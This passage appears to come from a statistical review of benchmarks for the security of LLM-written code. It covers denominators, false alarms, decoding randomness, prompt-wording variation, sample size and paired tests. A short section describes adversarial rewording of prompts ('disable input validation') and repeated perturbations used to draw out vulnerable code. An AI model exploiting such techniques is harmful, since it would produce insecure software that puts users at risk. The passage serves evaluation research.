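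The last column cannot be correct as described. A program that satisfies all four checks must pass the tests, so the figures can be no higher than the test pass rates of 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%. The reported figures for SVEN and SafeCoder almost exactly match the GPT-4o judge's, which suggests that only the judge's verdicts were counted. The corrected figures would still be far below the analysers' rates, but they would no longer support SafeCoder's apparent lead over SVEN.

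Tessa and colleagues also conclude that CodeQL overestimates security by 7 to 22 times, because its pass rate exceeds the test results by that factor. This ratio does not measure CodeQL's errors alone. In the invented example above, Model A's overall security rate is 2.7 times its joint rate even though every label is correct.

The abstract also uses the wrong denominator when it reports that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work. In the published table, these are shares of all expected outputs, including some that the models never produced. For SafeCoder, 37.0% of expected outputs were broken programs, while CodeQL passed 64.8% and flagged 8.7%. Depending on how many of the flagged programs were broken, between 28.3 and 37.0 of the 64.8 percentage points were broken, which is 44% to 57% of the outputs that CodeQL passed.

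Requiring every check to agree adds up their false alarms, just as it does with several analysers. Suppose that two analysers each wrongly reject 10% of the good programs, the security tests reject 5%, and an LLM judge rejects 15%. If these errors are independent, the share of good programs that gets through is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 65%.

A model whose true joint rate is 30% would then score about 20%, if the checks also catch every bad program. With a judge that wrongly rejects 46% of good programs, it would score about 12%. These two values for the judge are the ends of the range that *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found when frontier models judged whether single functions were vulnerable. The loss is smaller if the checks tend to reject the same good programs, but it is always at least the loss from the single check that wrongly rejects the most.

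False alarms could greatly affect Tessa and colleagues' results, because the judge rejected about 91% of SVEN's programs. Its totals are close to the tests' totals, but it may not have rejected the same programs. The researchers spot-checked its verdicts but did not publish its error rates.

*RealSec-bench* (2026) lets an LLM judge overrule an analyser's warning, but code that the analyser passes counts as secure without going to the judge. Reviewing only flagged code cannot find vulnerabilities the analyser missed, so the score is more likely to be too high.

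### Models that solve different tasks

The conditional rate may not separate security from programming ability, because a stronger model solves tasks that a weaker one cannot, and those extra tasks may be harder to solve securely. *DeepGuard* (2026), by contrast, argues that the rate isolates a model's security knowledge from its "general problem-solving capability".

Suppose that half of 100 tasks are easy and half are hard.

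| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Secure among working outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50 work, 40 secure | None work | 40/50 = 80% |
| Model D | 50 work, 45 secure | 50 work, 20 secure | 65/100 = 65% |

Model D writes more secure code for the easy tasks and is the only model to solve the hard ones, yet its conditional rate is 15 points lower. Statisticians call this *selection*, because each model's successes determine which tasks count towards its score.

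Selection also complicates before-and-after comparisons. PromSec raised GPT-3.5's conditional rate from 63% to 77%, but the number of working programs fell from 579 to 361. Part of the rise may come from losing the tasks that were hardest to solve securely.

Comparing models only on tasks that all of them solved removes this difference in tasks. In the example, Model D then leads by 90% to 80%. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) does this for code length, complexity, style and analyser warnings, using the 120 of 185 tasks that seven models solved under each of two prompts. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) scores each of six models separately on its own working programs and on the 271 of 450 tasks that all six solved.

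A fixed set of tasks can also rule out selection as the explanation for a result. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* poses the same scenarios at three scales, from a single function to a whole repository, and all six models solved 52 of the 150 scenarios at every scale. On those 52, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that worked but were vulnerable rose from 23.1% for functions to 42.3% for repositories, an increase that cannot come from a change in which scenarios the model solved.

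Comparing models only on the tasks they all solved supports a narrower claim. In the example, the shared tasks are all easy, so the comparison leaves out the hard ones, where 60% of Model D's working programs are vulnerable. Siddeeq and colleagues therefore say their comparison describes the jointly solved tasks, not everything the models wrote. The weakest model also strongly influences which tasks remain. GPT-4o-mini solved only 139 of the 185 CodeAssay tasks under one of the prompts, so the shared set could contain at most 139 tasks, even for comparing two models that each solved more than 180.

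## Variation between repeated outputs and between prompt wordings

A second team that repeats a study will get a different rate of vulnerable code, even with a perfect detector and a well-chosen denominator. The model may write different code for the same prompt, and the team may word the tasks differently or choose other tasks. Researchers often measure only the variation between repeated runs of the same prompts because that takes little effort, but it is often the smallest of the three.

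### Randomness in the model's answers

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(z/t), where z is the token's score and t is a setting called the *temperature*. Lower temperatures favour high-scoring tokens more strongly. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same code.

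Setting the temperature to 0 may not make a model's output repeatable. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 programming problems from three benchmarks to ChatGPT five times. At temperature 0, between 18% and 44% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. The suspected causes include rounding differences on graphics processors and the way some models send requests through different parts of their network. The researchers also reviewed 76 papers on code generation and found that only 21.1% had considered this variation between outputs.

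Those models are now out of date, and the study measured what the programs did, not whether they were secure. Two of its results still matter for study design. On the hardest benchmark, the average share of tests passed stayed at 15% to 16% whatever the temperature, so an average can be stable when single outputs are not. At temperature 0, five programs from a single request were almost always identical, while programs from five separate requests often differed. A researcher who collects all the repeats in one request can therefore underestimate the variation that users see.

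### How much information repeated outputs carry

Let p_i be the vulnerability rate of task i, meaning the share of outputs that would be vulnerable if the model answered that task endlessly. Suppose that researchers draw T tasks at random from a larger population and collect m independent outputs for each. The variance of the estimated rate is then

Var(p_i)/T + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(Tm),

where E is the average over tasks. The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from random decoding. Extra outputs per task shrink only the second.

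If p is the overall rate, a single output from a random task has variance p(1 − p), which is the sum of Var(p_i) and E[p_i(1 − p_i)]. The *within-task correlation* is the first part's share of that sum:

ρ = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p)).

It is 0 if every task has the same rate, and 1 if each task always produces the same verdict. Replacing Var(p_i) with ρp(1 − p) and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] with (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) turns the variance into

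p(1 − p)/(Tm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Independent outputs would have a variance of p(1 − p)/(Tm). The *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative, is therefore

Tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Firouzi and Ghafari's dataset has 108 tasks with ten outputs each, and 39% of the outputs are vulnerable. Treating all 1,080 outputs as independent gives a 95% margin of ±2.9 points. If the correlation between outputs for the same task (ρ) is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, the effective sample size is 1,080/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 169, and the margin is ±7.4 points.

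A correlation that high is realistic. In *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 54 C and Python scenarios that Pearce and colleagues had written for Copilot. They collected 47 to 60 valid programs per scenario at temperature 0.7, and found 994 of the 2,983 vulnerable. No program was vulnerable in 18 scenarios and every program was vulnerable in eight, so in nearly half of the scenarios a single output would have given the same vulnerability rate as the full set. The published counts give a ρ of about 0.71.

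| | GPT-4o, 108 tasks (ρ assumed) | ChatGPT, 54 tasks (ρ estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,080 | 2,983 |
| Within-task correlation | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Effective sample size | 169 | 75 |
| Margin for the same tasks again | ±1.8 | ±0.9 |
| Margin if outputs are treated as independent | ±2.9 | ±1.7 |
| Margin for new tasks of the same kind | ±7.4 | ±10.7 |

The usual confidence interval formula, which assumes independent outputs, gives an interval that is too wide for a claim about the tested tasks, where only decoding varies, and far too narrow for a claim about similar tasks in general.

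The correlation also depends on the model and on how researchers collect the outputs. For Copilot on the same 54 scenarios, the counts published in 2021 imply a ρ of only about 0.3. This may be partly because Pearce and colleagues discarded duplicate programs before counting, which removed the most similar outputs.

Researchers can get the wider margin without estimating ρ by using the standard deviation of the tasks' individual rates, as with Copilot's scenarios. For ChatGPT, the standard error is 40/√54, or about 5.5 points, and doubling it gives roughly the margin in the table. This method works for any number of outputs per task, provided the tasks resemble a random draw from the population of interest. Comparing two models requires a test that allows for the same clustering.

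### More outputs or more tasks

Adding outputs to a fixed set of tasks cannot raise the effective sample size above T/ρ. With 108 tasks and a ρ of 0.6, the limit is 180, and ten outputs per task already give 169. The table shows the margins for a vulnerability rate of 39%.

| Tasks | Outputs per task | Total outputs | Margin if ρ = 0.2 | Margin if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 108 | ±9.2 | ±9.2 |
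| 108 | 10 | 1,080 | ±4.9 | ±7.4 |
| 108 | 100 | 10,800 | ±4.2 | ±7.1 |
| 216 | 5 | 1,080 | ±3.9 | ±5.4 |
| 1,080 | 1 | 1,080 | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |

For the same number of outputs, more tasks always give a smaller margin unless ρ is 0. But a good task can take a day to write and test, while another output costs a few cents. If adding a task costs a and adding an output costs b, the most precise design for a given budget has about

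m = √( (a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

outputs per task. If a task costs as much as 100 outputs, this comes to about eight outputs per task when ρ is 0.6 and 20 when it is 0.2. Ten outputs per task can therefore be a sensible choice. The mistake is to analyse them as if they came from ten times as many tasks.

Repeated outputs are necessary when the question is about a single task, such as whether one change to its prompt makes the code less secure. Researchers then want to estimate p_i itself, and only more outputs for that task can make the estimate more precise.

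### What reruns cannot show

In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that adds security advice to the prompt. To see whether chance could have affected their results, they ran DeepSeek-V3 five times at temperature 0 on the same tasks from the CyberSecEval benchmark. The share of outputs rated secure deviated by at most 0.38%, and they called the effect of non-determinism negligible.

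The method raised DeepSeek-V3's security rate from 59.9% to 78.3% on the tested tasks, and the decoding noise measured across reruns is too small to explain the gap. But the reruns don't measure how the rate would vary with a different set of tasks. The published percentages imply a set of 1,066 tasks, and sampling variation in the tasks alone gives the 59.9% figure a margin of error of about ±2.9 points. If the model were perfectly deterministic, the deviation between runs would be zero, but that margin would be the same. Five runs would then yield 5,330 outputs with an effective sample size of 1,066.

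Tessa and colleagues describe two of the methods they tested, SVEN and SafeCoder, as having "zero variance" between runs. They generated 25 outputs per prompt with SVEN and 100 with SafeCoder, at temperature 0.4, and always started the random number generator from the same seed. A fixed seed repeats the same random choices, which helps others reproduce the result. Another seed would produce different programs and probably a different rate, so the variance is unmeasured rather than zero. For the third method, PromSec, they generated one output per prompt, which is enough for a valid margin of error on the overall rate but not for measuring how much of the variation comes from decoding.

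Error bars can have the same limitation. *SecDrift* (2026), which studies whether naming an industry in the prompt changes the security of the code, covers only nine weaknesses. Its baseline has five outputs per model for each weakness, at temperature 0.7. Its error bars show the variation between these repeats, which the paper correctly describes as the randomness of decoding. A reader who takes them as the uncertainty about a model's security will be far too confident, because if ρ is 0.6, the nine baseline prompts cannot give more information than 15 independent outputs per model, however many times each is repeated.

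Mahmud and colleagues generated C++ programs for their 851 contest problems three times with each of three models, at temperature 1.0. Across the three runs, the sanitisers flagged 8.2% to 8.9% of Gemma's compiled programs, 8.5% to 10.3% of LLaMA's and 9.5% to 10.0% of Qwen's. The human rate was 2.6%, lower than every model's rate in every run.

The small spread between the three generations is good evidence that the gap is not an accident of decoding. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the gap is a stable property of the models, but all three generations used the same problems and instruction. Their main evidence that it would hold for other contest problems is a separate regression that groups programs by problem. This regression gives an interval of 1.5 to 3.0 times the human odds of a sanitiser error, which is much wider than the spread between generations might suggest.

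The detector also affects how stable the results look across reruns. With the formal checker ESBMC, the failure rate varied between generations by 2.1 points for Gemma, 4.2 for LLaMA and 7.6 for Qwen. ESBMC reached a verdict on only about 280 Qwen programs per generation, and the set of problems they covered varied, so larger swings are to be expected.

### Whether temperature changes the vulnerability rate

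Temperature controls how much outputs vary, but studies disagree about whether it also changes their average security. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) found no significant association between temperature and vulnerabilities in 4,200 outputs for Chrome browser extensions (p = 0.60). *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports that temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 raised the share of secure code by 38.2 points on average.

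The first result does not rule out a small effect of temperature. With five settings and about 840 outputs at each, a difference of three or four points could easily go undetected. A 38-point difference would have been detected, so the two studies conflict, at least for the models and tasks they used.

Both results are possible because output at temperature 0 doesn't show how close in probability the alternatives were. Suppose a model at temperature 1 writes the unsafe version of a function 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it may write the unsafe version every time, so raising the temperature makes its code safer. If it instead writes the safe version 60% of the time at temperature 1, raising the temperature makes its code less safe. The overall effect then depends on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark contains. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* explains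 a safety gain in the first way, reporting that secure ways of calling library functions that are rare in the training data rose from 12.4% of generated code at temperature 0 to 28.7% at temperature 1. Code is also more often broken at high temperatures, which could contribute to the measured gain because analysers often pass broken code.

A vulnerability rate describes a model at a particular temperature, so if two papers used different settings, the difference between their rates may partly reflect those settings. Trends can be less sensitive to temperature than the rates themselves. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B wrote more vulnerable code as the prompts became less well formed, according to three LLM judges. Temperature changed the size of the rates but not this pattern.

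The fine-tuning study also recommends testing temperature settings on 100 to 200 prompts, because results usually settle to within ±2 points after 50 samples. A running average settles partly because each new output changes it less, so its steadiness doesn't show that it is accurate. At a secure rate of 80%, 50 independent outputs leave a margin of error of ±11 points.

### One-character changes

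Sternfeld and colleagues measured the effect of very small changes in prompt wording, using 108 tasks from the CWEval benchmark in five programming languages. They altered each token of every prompt in 18 ways: six single-letter substitutions, six three-letter changes and six replacements of the whole token with a similar one. Prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the language and model, so each task had roughly 2,000 variants. They ran the variants through three models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen3-Coder, at temperature 0.

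The researchers first ran each unchanged prompt three times. The verdicts differed in only 2 of 324 combinations of model and task, so decoding noise could explain very few of the later changes in verdict.

In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a request for a function that unpacks an archive made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a check, so an attacker's archive could write files outside the intended folder. But in another prompt, altering the words "user ID" or a sample ID made Qwen3-Coder add a check it had previously omitted. Overall, the changes did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and changes in the middle of a prompt did the most harm.

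These experiments show that tiny changes can matter, but not that a typical typo does. The main analysis counts a task as affected if at least ten of its variants, about one in 200, changed the outcome. For most tokens where any change mattered, only a few of the 18 changes had an effect. In Python, many tasks were affected, but each by a small share of its variants, while in Go, few tasks were affected, but strongly.

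Temperature 0 may also exaggerate the effect of prompt wording, because a slight shift in the scores can change which token ranks highest and with it the whole program. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8 with ten outputs per prompt. They counted a variant only if its results differed significantly from those of the original prompt after correcting for the large number of tests. Every combination of model and language still had tasks with such variants. With ten outputs per prompt, this check can detect only large effects. For example, a fall from ten successes to five has a p-value of about 0.03 even before the correction.

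### Rewording a whole prompt

Tessa and colleagues made larger changes by having GPT-4o rewrite the comments in each prompt, either as informal questions a student might ask or with the security advice reversed, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". The first three rows below use each method's original evaluation, which relies on a static analyser. The next three give the share of expected outputs that passed CodeSecEval's tests for both function and security.

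| | Original prompts | Informal questions | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, analyser | 93.7% | about 85% | about 81% |
| SafeCoder, analyser | 89.0% | 86.3% | 80.6% |
| PromSec, analyser | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| SVEN, tests | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder, tests | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec, tests | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

In the analyser's results, reversing the advice harmed SVEN and SafeCoder more than informal wording did. In the tests, SafeCoder did worse with the informal questions, partly because it often produced nothing. The share of expected outputs it generated fell from 73.4% to 45.7%. CodeQL passed 88% of the programs SafeCoder did produce for the original prompts and 82% for the informal ones. Missing code therefore accounts for most of SafeCoder's apparent loss of security on this benchmark.

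The test results for SVEN and SafeCoder come from 67 tasks with ten outputs each. SafeCoder's result fell from 3.0% to 1.3%, or from about 20 programs to about 9. Those 20 programs could come from as few as two tasks, and the 9 from just one. Researchers would need several informal versions of each prompt to attribute a difference to informality rather than to the particular sentences that GPT-4o wrote.

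Mahmud and colleagues tested another ordinary prompt change, adding examples, on 100 of their C++ problems. The examples were two human solutions that had passed every test and raised no sanitiser error. Among programs that ran at least one test, the share with a sanitiser error fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, but the odds ratio of 0.75 has an interval from 0.49 to 1.17. With only 20 errors under the new prompt, the experiment could detect only reductions of about half or more.

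### Sampling wordings and reporting the spread

If each task has only one wording, the variance between tasks includes the variance between wordings, and evaluators cannot separate the two. Suppose that, in the example of 108 tasks with a ρ of 0.6, wording accounts for 30% of the variance between prompts. With ten outputs per task, the margin is ±7.4 points if all ten come from one wording and ±6.5 points if two come from each of five wordings. Using five wordings also lets evaluators estimate how much wording matters.

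An instruction that appears in every prompt is a bigger problem, because adding tasks doesn't average out its effect. Mahmud and colleagues' main experiment began every prompt by telling the model that it was a competitive programming assistant. If rates under different standard instructions have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, using only one instruction contributes 3.8 points to a study's standard error, however many tasks it includes. With five instructions, that contribution falls to 3.8/√5, or 1.7 points.

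To sample wordings, researchers can ask several developers to phrase each task, or write rewordings according to fixed rules. *The Language of Security* (2026) takes the second approach, splitting each LLMSecEval prompt into its grammatical parts and creating variants that each lack exactly one part. Fixed rules make the variants reproducible, but removing a phrase can also remove a requirement, so researchers should check that every version still asks for the same program and that the same tests apply. They should choose the set of wordings before they see any results and give every model the whole set.

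Researchers should report the average rate, the rate for each standard instruction, and the share of tasks whose verdict changes with the wording. They need the last figure because changes can cancel out. For example, if rewording the prompts for 100 programs makes ten secure programs vulnerable and ten vulnerable programs secure, the rate stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed. Researchers also need to rerun the unchanged prompts, as Sternfeld and colleagues did, and subtract the share of verdicts that change without any rewording.

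Results for hostile prompts should be reported separately. A typo such as "otherwiseV" doesn't change the program a developer wants, but someone who writes "disable input validation" is requesting a different program, and a model that complies has followed its instructions. Tessa and colleagues call both of their rewrites attacks, but only the informal version resembles how an ordinary user might phrase the task.

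An attacker can also keep trying until something works. If one in 200 small changes to a prompt makes the output vulnerable, a random typo does so 0.5% of the time, but someone who can test 1,000 independent changes has a 99% chance of finding a harmful one. An average over ordinary wordings estimates the developer's risk. A study that measures the attacker's success rate has to state how many attempts it allowed and what the attacker could see.

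## Sample size and the comparison of two models

When a study compares two models, chance affects both rates, so the difference between them is usually less certain than either rate alone. The 2023 replication of the Copilot study is a good worked example because Majdinasab and colleagues published the counts for every scenario. They gave a newer version of Copilot the Python scenarios that Pearce and colleagues had used in 2021, and the share of vulnerable outputs fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. They report 550 and 447 outputs over 28 scenarios in the text, but 572 and 411 outputs over 29 scenarios in their table. The published percentages match the table, so the calculations below use those counts.

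### Testing the fall in Copilot's rate

The 983 outputs come from only 29 scenarios. If all the outputs were independent, the fall of 9.3 points would be about 3.1 times its standard error, with a p-value of about 0.002. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between outputs from the same scenario, the effective sample sizes are much smaller, and the fall is only about 1.0 times its standard error.

The table makes it possible to drop that assumption. Suppose that scenario i had x_i vulnerable outputs out of n_i in the original study and y_i out of m_i in the replication. Let r and s be the two overall rates, and N and M the total numbers of outputs. The scenario's contribution to the error in the difference is

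u_i = (x_i − r n_i)/N − (y_i − s m_i)/M,

and the standard error is √( (29/28) × Σu_i² ), or 7.5 points. This is a *clustered* standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends whenever results come in related groups. The fall is now 1.2 times its standard error.

Other reasonable analyses of the same table give different answers.

| Analysis | Fall, in points | 95% interval | p-value |
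|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs treated as independent | 9.3 | 3 to 15 | 0.002 |
| Clustered by scenario | 9.3 | −6 to 25 | 0.23 |
| Every scenario weighted equally | 18.8 | 4 to 33 | 0.01 |
| Weighted equally, clustered by weakness | 18.8 | 1 to 37 | 0.04 |
| Copilot's top suggestion only | 20.7 | −1 to 43 | 0.15 |

The fall doubles with equal weights because the number of outputs per scenario changed between the studies. One scenario, in which users change their email address, accounted for 10 of the 572 outputs in the original study but 32 of the 411 in the replication, and 19 of those 32 were vulnerable. If every scenario had kept its original share of the outputs, the replication's rate would have been 22% instead of 27%. Equal weighting is easier to defend here, because the number of distinct programs Copilot writes for a scenario is a poor measure of the scenario's importance. But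 researchers need to choose the weights before they see the results, because one choice gives a p-value of 0.23 and the other 0.01.

Even a very small p-value would not show that Copilot had improved, because the procedure also changed between the two studies. Pearce and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing the text of the programs, so they counted two programs that differed only in their variable names as separate outputs. Majdinasab and colleagues compared the programs' structure and kept only one program from such a pair. In one scenario, this rule and the removal of code with syntax errors left a single output, which was secure, and the recorded rate of vulnerable outputs fell from 24% to 0%. In a scenario about storing passwords, the rate fell from 90% to 0%, but most of the new outputs contained errors and the reviewers had marked them as not vulnerable.

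The detector also changed. Pearce and colleagues had written their own CodeQL queries for four of the scenarios, and these no longer worked with the newer CodeQL. In those four scenarios, vulnerable outputs fell from 20 of 73 to 0 of 53. Without those scenarios, the equally weighted fall is 15.4 points (p = 0.04).

### Paired tests

Both versions of Copilot faced the same scenarios, so their results can be compared scenario by scenario. When there is one output per task, the standard method is *McNemar's exact test*. It starts from a table that counts each combination of verdicts on the two versions, here for Copilot's top suggestions.

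| | Secure in the replication | Vulnerable in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure in the original** | 15 | 3 |
| **Vulnerable in the original** | 9 | 2 |

The rate fell from 11 of 29 to 5 of 29. In 17 scenarios, the verdict stayed the same, so they do not favour either version. Of the 12 that changed, nine improved and three got worse. If the two versions were equally secure, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 in 12 tosses:

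2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 2¹² = 0.15.

With twice as many scenarios and the same pattern, the split would be 18 to 6 and the p-value 0.02.

When each task has several outputs, a *bootstrap* that resamples tasks can replace McNemar's test, which would treat each output as a separate task. The researcher draws 29 scenarios at random from the 29, with replacement, and includes all outputs from both versions each time a scenario is drawn. The researcher then calculates the difference between the versions for this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Resampling single outputs instead would wrongly treat them as independent.

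Pairing helps when the two models find the same tasks difficult. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so a positive covariance makes the comparison more precise. Miller expects this for most pairs of language models and calls the gain "free", since it takes no extra data. For the two versions of Copilot there was almost no gain. The correlation between their scenario rates was only 0.05, and pairing reduced the standard error of the equally weighted difference from 7.2 to 7.0 points. Researchers should therefore report how often the models' verdicts differed, so that others can plan with a realistic figure.

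### How many tasks a comparison needs

The *power* of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two models tested on separate sets of independent tasks, with one output per task, the number of tasks needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / δ²,

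where p_A and p_B are the true rates and δ is the gap between them. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. Telling apart rates of 45% and 55% takes about 390 tasks per model. For a gap of 5 points around 50%, the figure is about 1,570, because halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks.

If both models get the same tasks, the middle factor becomes d − δ², where d is the share of tasks on which their verdicts differ. When the verdicts are independent and both models' rates are close to 50%, they differ on about half of the tasks, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. If they differ on 30% of tasks, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 230 tasks and a 5-point gap about 930. If they differ on 20%, it takes about 150 and 620.

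The table reverses the calculation and gives the smallest gap between two models that each of four security benchmarks can detect with 80% power, for rates near 50% and one output per task. CodeGuard+ here refers to the benchmark, not the method of the same name described earlier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Without pairing | Paired, verdicts differ on 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | 91 | 20 points | 15 points |
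| CWEval | 119 | 18 points | 14 points |
| CodeSecEval | 180 | 15 points | 11 points |
| SecCodePLT+ | 1,201 | 6 points | 4 points |

On the three smaller benchmarks, a study will usually miss a true improvement of 5 or even 10 points. When a true improvement that small does produce a significant result, the estimate is probably too large, because only overestimates are big enough to reach significance.

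Miller calculates in an example that it takes 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The example assumes that questions range evenly from impossible to certain, that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and that the answers have no randomness. Under those assumptions, the paired difference has a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses, so the number of questions should be about 727.

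Sampling several outputs per task also helps, but how much depends on the model. With the same spread of difficulty and random answers, ten outputs per task instead of one on 198 tasks lowers the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points. With the within-task correlation of 0.71 that ChatGPT showed on the Copilot scenarios, the gap would fall only from 11.3 to 8.7 points.

All these figures assume that the tasks are independent, which is often untrue. LLMSecEval's 150 prompts come from 54 scenarios. If results on prompts from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 150 prompts carry about as much information as 79 independent ones.

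Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school mathematics problems built from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Even when whole templates were resampled, nominal 95% intervals from ten templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. In another test, all 40 tasks came from a single software project, and a bootstrap that resampled projects never gave an interval containing the true score because it had only one project to draw.

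Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from earlier results. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary. The prediction was within 3% if the tasks came from at least two projects. If security researchers publish a verdict for every output on every task, others can plan their studies in the same way.

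### A test of four models on 200 tasks

These limits also apply to a July 2026 test of recent models. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from two benchmarks. Checkmarx, a security company, funded the test. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task targeted.

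The gap between working and secure code is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between models are less certain. If each rate comes from one output on each of the 200 tasks, the best model has 72 working and secure answers and the worst has 48. Without pairing the results by task, the 95% confidence interval for that 12-point gap is 3 to 21 points. If each rate comes from only 100 tasks, the interval is −1 to 25 points. Lagonsin's article does not give the number of tasks behind each rate. The best and worst of four models also tend to look further apart than two models chosen in advance.

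The models in between are even harder to rank. If the four rates were evenly spaced, neighbouring models would be 4 points apart, and separating two of them would take about 2,100 tasks per model without pairing. A paired comparison would still need nearly 1,000 tasks if the two models' verdicts differed on 20% of them.

Kabanov also added a general instruction to follow good security practice, which raised the rate by 1 to 8 points on the tasks set in real code repositories. A gain of one point on at most 200 tasks is a net change of at most two tasks. The effect was larger when Kabanov asked for a threat model before the code and a security review afterward, and 47% to 56% of answers were then both working and secure. If those rates cover the same tasks, every model gained at least 11 points, which is about the smallest gain that 200 paired tasks can reliably detect.

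### Small counts and rare vulnerabilities

The usual confidence interval fails when counts are small. If none of ten outputs is vulnerable, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if ten outputs had proved that the model never writes the vulnerability. Wilson's interval avoids this. For an observed share p among n independent outputs and z = 1.96, it is

( p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

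The 95% Wilson interval for 0 of 10 runs from 0% to 28%. For the Copilot scenario left with one secure output, the interval runs from 0% to 79%, which includes the original 24%.

Miller recommends the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. They simulated test results from models with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also missed the true rate too often.

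Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely and updates from the data. For 0 of 10, the Bayesian interval also ends at about 28%. For paired or clustered questions, only their Bayesian methods kept coverage close to 95%. That comparison favours the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the simulation drew the true rates from the distributions those methods assume. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

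Ratios are particularly unstable when one count is small. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* compares patches by Llama 3.3 with developers' patches for about 21,000 issues in open-source Python projects. It counts a new vulnerability when at least two of three analysers report it in the same file. By that rule, Llama introduced 185 new vulnerabilities and the developers 20, which the paper describes as "nearly 9×" more.

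If a and b are independent counts of rare events, an approximate 95% interval for their ratio runs from

(a/b) / e^w to (a/b) × e^w, where w = 1.96 √(1/a + 1/b).

The ratio of 185 to 20 is 9.3, with an interval of 5.8 to 14.7. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count, so testing a second model on the same issues would hardly narrow the interval. Vulnerabilities probably also cluster within projects. If that tripled the variance, the interval would be about 4 to 21. Llama's count is clearly higher by this measure, but the interval is much too wide to support a figure as exact as "nine times".

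A large ratio can also describe a small absolute difference. Here, the analysers agreed on about 9 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 of Llama's patches and 1 per 1,000 of the developers'. The paper also tests three AI agents on a subset of 2,294 issues. At the rate above, developers would have introduced only about two vulnerabilities in that subset, and a ratio calculated from a count of two is uncertain by a factor of at least four in each direction.

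### No significant difference is not equality

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that two models are similar or that the study was too small to detect a difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Shah and Sharma, 2026) tested how well models repair 130 known bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite fixed 42 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fixed 52. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.053, and the paper calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable" and their correctness "comparable". That p-value corresponds to 16 bugs that only Qwen fixed and 6 that only DeepSeek fixed. The confidence interval for the difference in repair rates is roughly 0 to 15 percentage points, so the data fit a 15-point gap about as well as no gap.

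In the same paper, a smaller Qwen model fixed 40 bugs and was significantly worse than the 14B model (p = 0.012). DeepSeek's total differed from the smaller Qwen model's by only two bugs, yet DeepSeek counts as comparable to the 14B model.

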